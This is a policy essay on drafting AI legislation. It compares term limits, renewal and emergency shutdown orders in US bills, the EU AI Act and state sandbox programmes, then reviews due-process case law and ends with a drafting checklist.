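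Lieu's bill does more to ensure that a revocation takes effect. It would require companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from such a system to maintain the technical ability to stop it, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. After an order, the company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would have to check by audit, remote data or inspection. These checks matter because a company's confirmation alone is poor evidence that a revocation worked. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights so that officials could reverse a mistaken shutdown.

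When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. This could make officials more willing to act, since they wouldn't have to choose between a full shutdown and nothing.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A rule like that keeps an unreleased model off the market while officials are undecided, unless the law treats a lack of response as approval.

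If approval to release an AI model has no expiry date, the government has to act to end the permission after release, and the model has the same standing permission as one that never needed approval. If the approval lasts a year, the developer has to return with evidence from actual use to renew it. A bill that requires approval before release should therefore have separate clauses on the first approval, its renewal and its early withdrawal.

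*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text. Jacobs, a California Democrat, promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement also promises due process but does not specify how long an emergency order would last. Transformer reports that most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

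The sponsors could combine the better parts of the two House bills. The FRONTIER Act includes an end date and conditions for lifting an order, while Lieu's bill provides early access to a court and a check that the model has stopped.

### Permissions that run out

Article 44 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, limits how long certificates that outside inspectors issue for high-risk AI systems remain valid. A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and at most four years for AI on a separate list of sensitive uses. The provider can apply for further periods of the same length, but the inspector must reassess the system each time. If the system stops meeting the requirements before the certificate expires, the inspector can suspend, restrict or withdraw it, but must give reasons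 and take account of any fixes.

These end dates apply to only some AI systems. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system, so there is no outside certificate to expire. The general-purpose models behind chatbots don't need a certificate either, so the European Commission has to act to restrict them. Article 44 also has no continuation rule, so a shortage of inspectors could cause the same trouble as it did for medical devices, whose certificates also last at most five years.

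Some US states give companies temporary permission to test AI under relaxed rules. Under Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024, a state office can sign an agreement with a company for 12 months and extend it once for another 12. Texas allows tests of up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause. When the time runs out, the ordinary law applies again without anyone having to order the company to stop.

Utah's limit of one extension prevents repeated renewals from turning a trial into a permanent exemption. After two years, the state has to change its law or let the company's exemption end. The limit could end a useful trial because the legislature was too busy to act, but the company knows the end date from the start and can warn its customers.

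### When the statute itself expires

When an AI law expires, the regulator loses the powers that law gave it, so the effect depends on what those powers were. The Utah act was due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature moved the date to July 2027. If it lapses, the state loses the office that supervises the trials. If a federal licensing law lapsed, developers could be free to proceed without approval, even if each licence under it had a strict one-year term.

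A drafter can reduce this risk by giving the statute a review date instead of an end date, or by letting core duties such as incident reporting continue after the rest of the law expires. If legislators insist on a full end date, the law needs a transition clause for licences and restriction orders already in force. A licence that outlasts the regulator is worse than one that ends with it, because nobody can revoke it.

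Congress can also put an end date on its limits on the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress did nothing more, the states would then regain their powers, so this lapse would increase oversight. The July FRONTIER Act would override state rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports with no end date. Trahan's revised version wouldn't override stronger state laws, according to Transformer, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states can add to.

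| Law or proposal | What has a term | Length | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Provisional order | 45 days at most | The restriction ends |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Final order | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | The restriction ends |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developer's disclosure statement | One year, renewed by filing | Authority to operate ends |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown order | No end date | The restriction continues |
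| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on the approval clause | An unreleased model stays unreleased, unless silence counts as approval |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Emergency order | Sponsors still drafting the text | Depends on the final text |
| EU AI Act | Outside inspector's certificate | Four or five years at most | The permission ends |
| Utah trials | Relief from certain rules | 12 months, one extension | The permission ends |
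| Texas trials | Relief from certain rules | 36 months, longer for good cause | The permission ends |
| Utah AI Policy Act | The statute | Until July 2027 | The supervising office closes |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Override of state AI laws | Three years | States regain their powers |

### Which side should have to act

Emergency orders need an end date mainly because officials issue them when they have the least evidence. In the first days they may have one company's report and no outside tests. By day 90, other researchers have had time to repeat the tests and the developer has had time to change the model. To keep an order that lapses without a new finding, officials have to look at that evidence, whereas they can avoid admitting a mistake by leaving an indefinite order in place.

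Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) criticises the government's standards for judging models as opaque and its oversight as unpredictable. The accompanying *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) asks the administration to describe its public process and standards within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. An end date gives Congress and the courts a fixed time to ask for officials' evidence, though it can't make officials publish it.

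Indefinite orders also carry a risk of political retaliation. An official who wants to punish a company can keep its model offline under such an order by not replying to the company. To renew an expiring order, the official has to sign a finding, which a court may later read.

Supporters of expiring permissions reply that delay favours a developer whose model is already running. The risk can also change after release, as users discover new ways around the safeguards or connect the model to new tools, so an approval based on tests from January may no longer reflect the risk in December.

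An expiring restriction can also lapse by accident. Suppose an order is justified for a full year and needs four renewals. If each has a 5% chance of failing because of a vacancy or a missed deadline, the chance that all four succeed is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%. A dangerous model would then have nearly a one-in-five chance of returning to use early. The July FRONTIER Act makes this worse by combining expiring restrictions with permissions that no official has to renew on safety grounds, so almost every failure by officials leaves the model running.

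That default is reasonable for most models, because most don't threaten a catastrophe and people depend on them, but it is hard to defend for a model that has shown a dangerous ability in tests. A law could give ordinary models indefinite permission, put only the most dangerous class on a fixed term, and give every emergency order an end date. It should then specify that a licence that expires during an emergency order stays expired when the order ends. Otherwise a developer could get its permission back without the review it missed.

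### What officials can ask for in return

An official who can refuse a renewal can also ask for something in exchange for granting it. Some requests are legitimate, such as fixing a fault the review found. Others might concern the company's political speech, its prices for government customers or its behaviour in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic got its models back after agreeing to cooperate on future models too. That may have been sensible, but a company whose product is offline is in a weak position to decline.

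Revocation gives officials similar power, and they always have it if they can revoke at any time. Renewal makes the pressure more predictable, because the company, its rivals and lobbyists all know when the company will need a signature. Very short terms would make the bargaining almost continuous.

The best safeguard is a closed list of grounds for refusal, with a duty to renew if none applies. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires the secretary to rescind an emergency order once its conditions are met. The law can also forbid conditions unrelated to the grounds for refusal, and require officials to publish their reasons and a log of their meetings with the company. The company might not complain about an unusual condition because it will need the same officials next year, so its customers, competitors and outside researchers need enough published information to spot one.

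Separating the testers from the person who signs would also help. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary appoints a new under secretary for AI security and must consult them, but can ignore their advice. A provisional order doesn't require a technical assessment. This allows fast action, but one political appointee could stop a model against the advice of the technical staff, or leave a dangerous one running. Requiring the secretary to publish the staff's assessment with any decision that departs from it would discourage both kinds of interference.

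### Hearings before and after

US constitutional law may protect a company less when a permission expires than when an official revokes it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no constitutional right to a hearing, because nothing entitled him to another year. A court might treat a one-year AI licence the same way if the statute leaves renewal to the official's discretion. If the statute instead promises renewal to every applicant who passes a published test, the company has a stronger claim to a hearing.

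On the same day, the Court limited the use of non-renewal as punishment. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, a Texas teacher said his college had not renewed his contract because he had criticised its governing board. The Court held that he could sue over retaliation for his speech even if he had no right to be rehired. An AI company could make the same argument, but it would have to prove the official's motive, which is much easier when the law requires written reasons.

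In an emergency, the government can often act before holding a hearing, but it can't delay the hearing too long. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but ruled for the trainer because state law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court upheld a law under which a suspended bank official might wait 90 days for a decision. A grand jury had already charged the official with a crime, so an independent body had examined the evidence.

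The FRONTIER Act's maximum wait of 40 days is well within what the Court allowed in *Mallen*. But its provisional orders can be based on one official's preliminary view, and a 45-day order has nearly expired by day 40, so the situation is closer to the one the trainer complained about. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an answer within five days but guarantees a hearing only before the government imposes a fine, not on the order itself. An independent check in the first week, even by a single judge or a small technical panel, would strengthen either bill.

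The company must also be able to respond to the evidence at a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer all the information the secretary relied on. If some of it is classified, the law could let a lawyer with a security clearance see it on the company's behalf. Without such a rule, the government would have to choose between exposing an intelligence source and losing the case.

### A drafting checklist

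These points apply to a licence for a model and, with shorter periods, to an order against one.

1. Set the term in days or in units of use, and specify the event that starts the count. For an order, this could be the moment when the developer receives it. For a licence, it should be the date of the last completed review, so that a late review doesn't give the holder extra time.
2. List the events that trigger an early review. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification is a useful start, because it includes releasing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model. Add serious incidents and new ways around the safeguards. The holder should be able to ask for an early review too, once it has fixed a fault.
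3. State who has the burden of proof and how much proof is enough. The applicant can reasonably carry it at a scheduled renewal, where the tests are known in advance, and the government in an emergency. "Adequate evidence", the FRONTIER Act's standard at a hearing, leaves a good deal to argue about.
4. Attach a result to every official deadline. The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order, but nothing follows if the answer is late. Lieu's bill treats silence as a refusal, which at least tells the company where it stands.
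5. Limit any continuation rule, which section 558(c) fails to do. A clause might read: "If the holder applied on time, the licence continues for 90 days, for the reviewed version only, and then ends unless the agency has renewed it."
6. Specify what the holder may do while a decision is pending. It might keep serving existing customers but accept no new ones, and it should not release the weights. When a licence ends, hospitals and similar users may need a fixed period to move to another model.
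7. Name the court, the time limit for appealing and whether the order stays in force meanwhile. Let the court rule on a short order even after it has lapsed, or officials can avoid review by keeping orders brief. Let the developer appeal again if the facts change.
8. Keep the emergency power separate from the renewal process, so that an official who merely dislikes a renewal application can't call it an emergency. The emergency clause needs its own threshold, a short term and a way to correct a missed deadline when the danger is still there.
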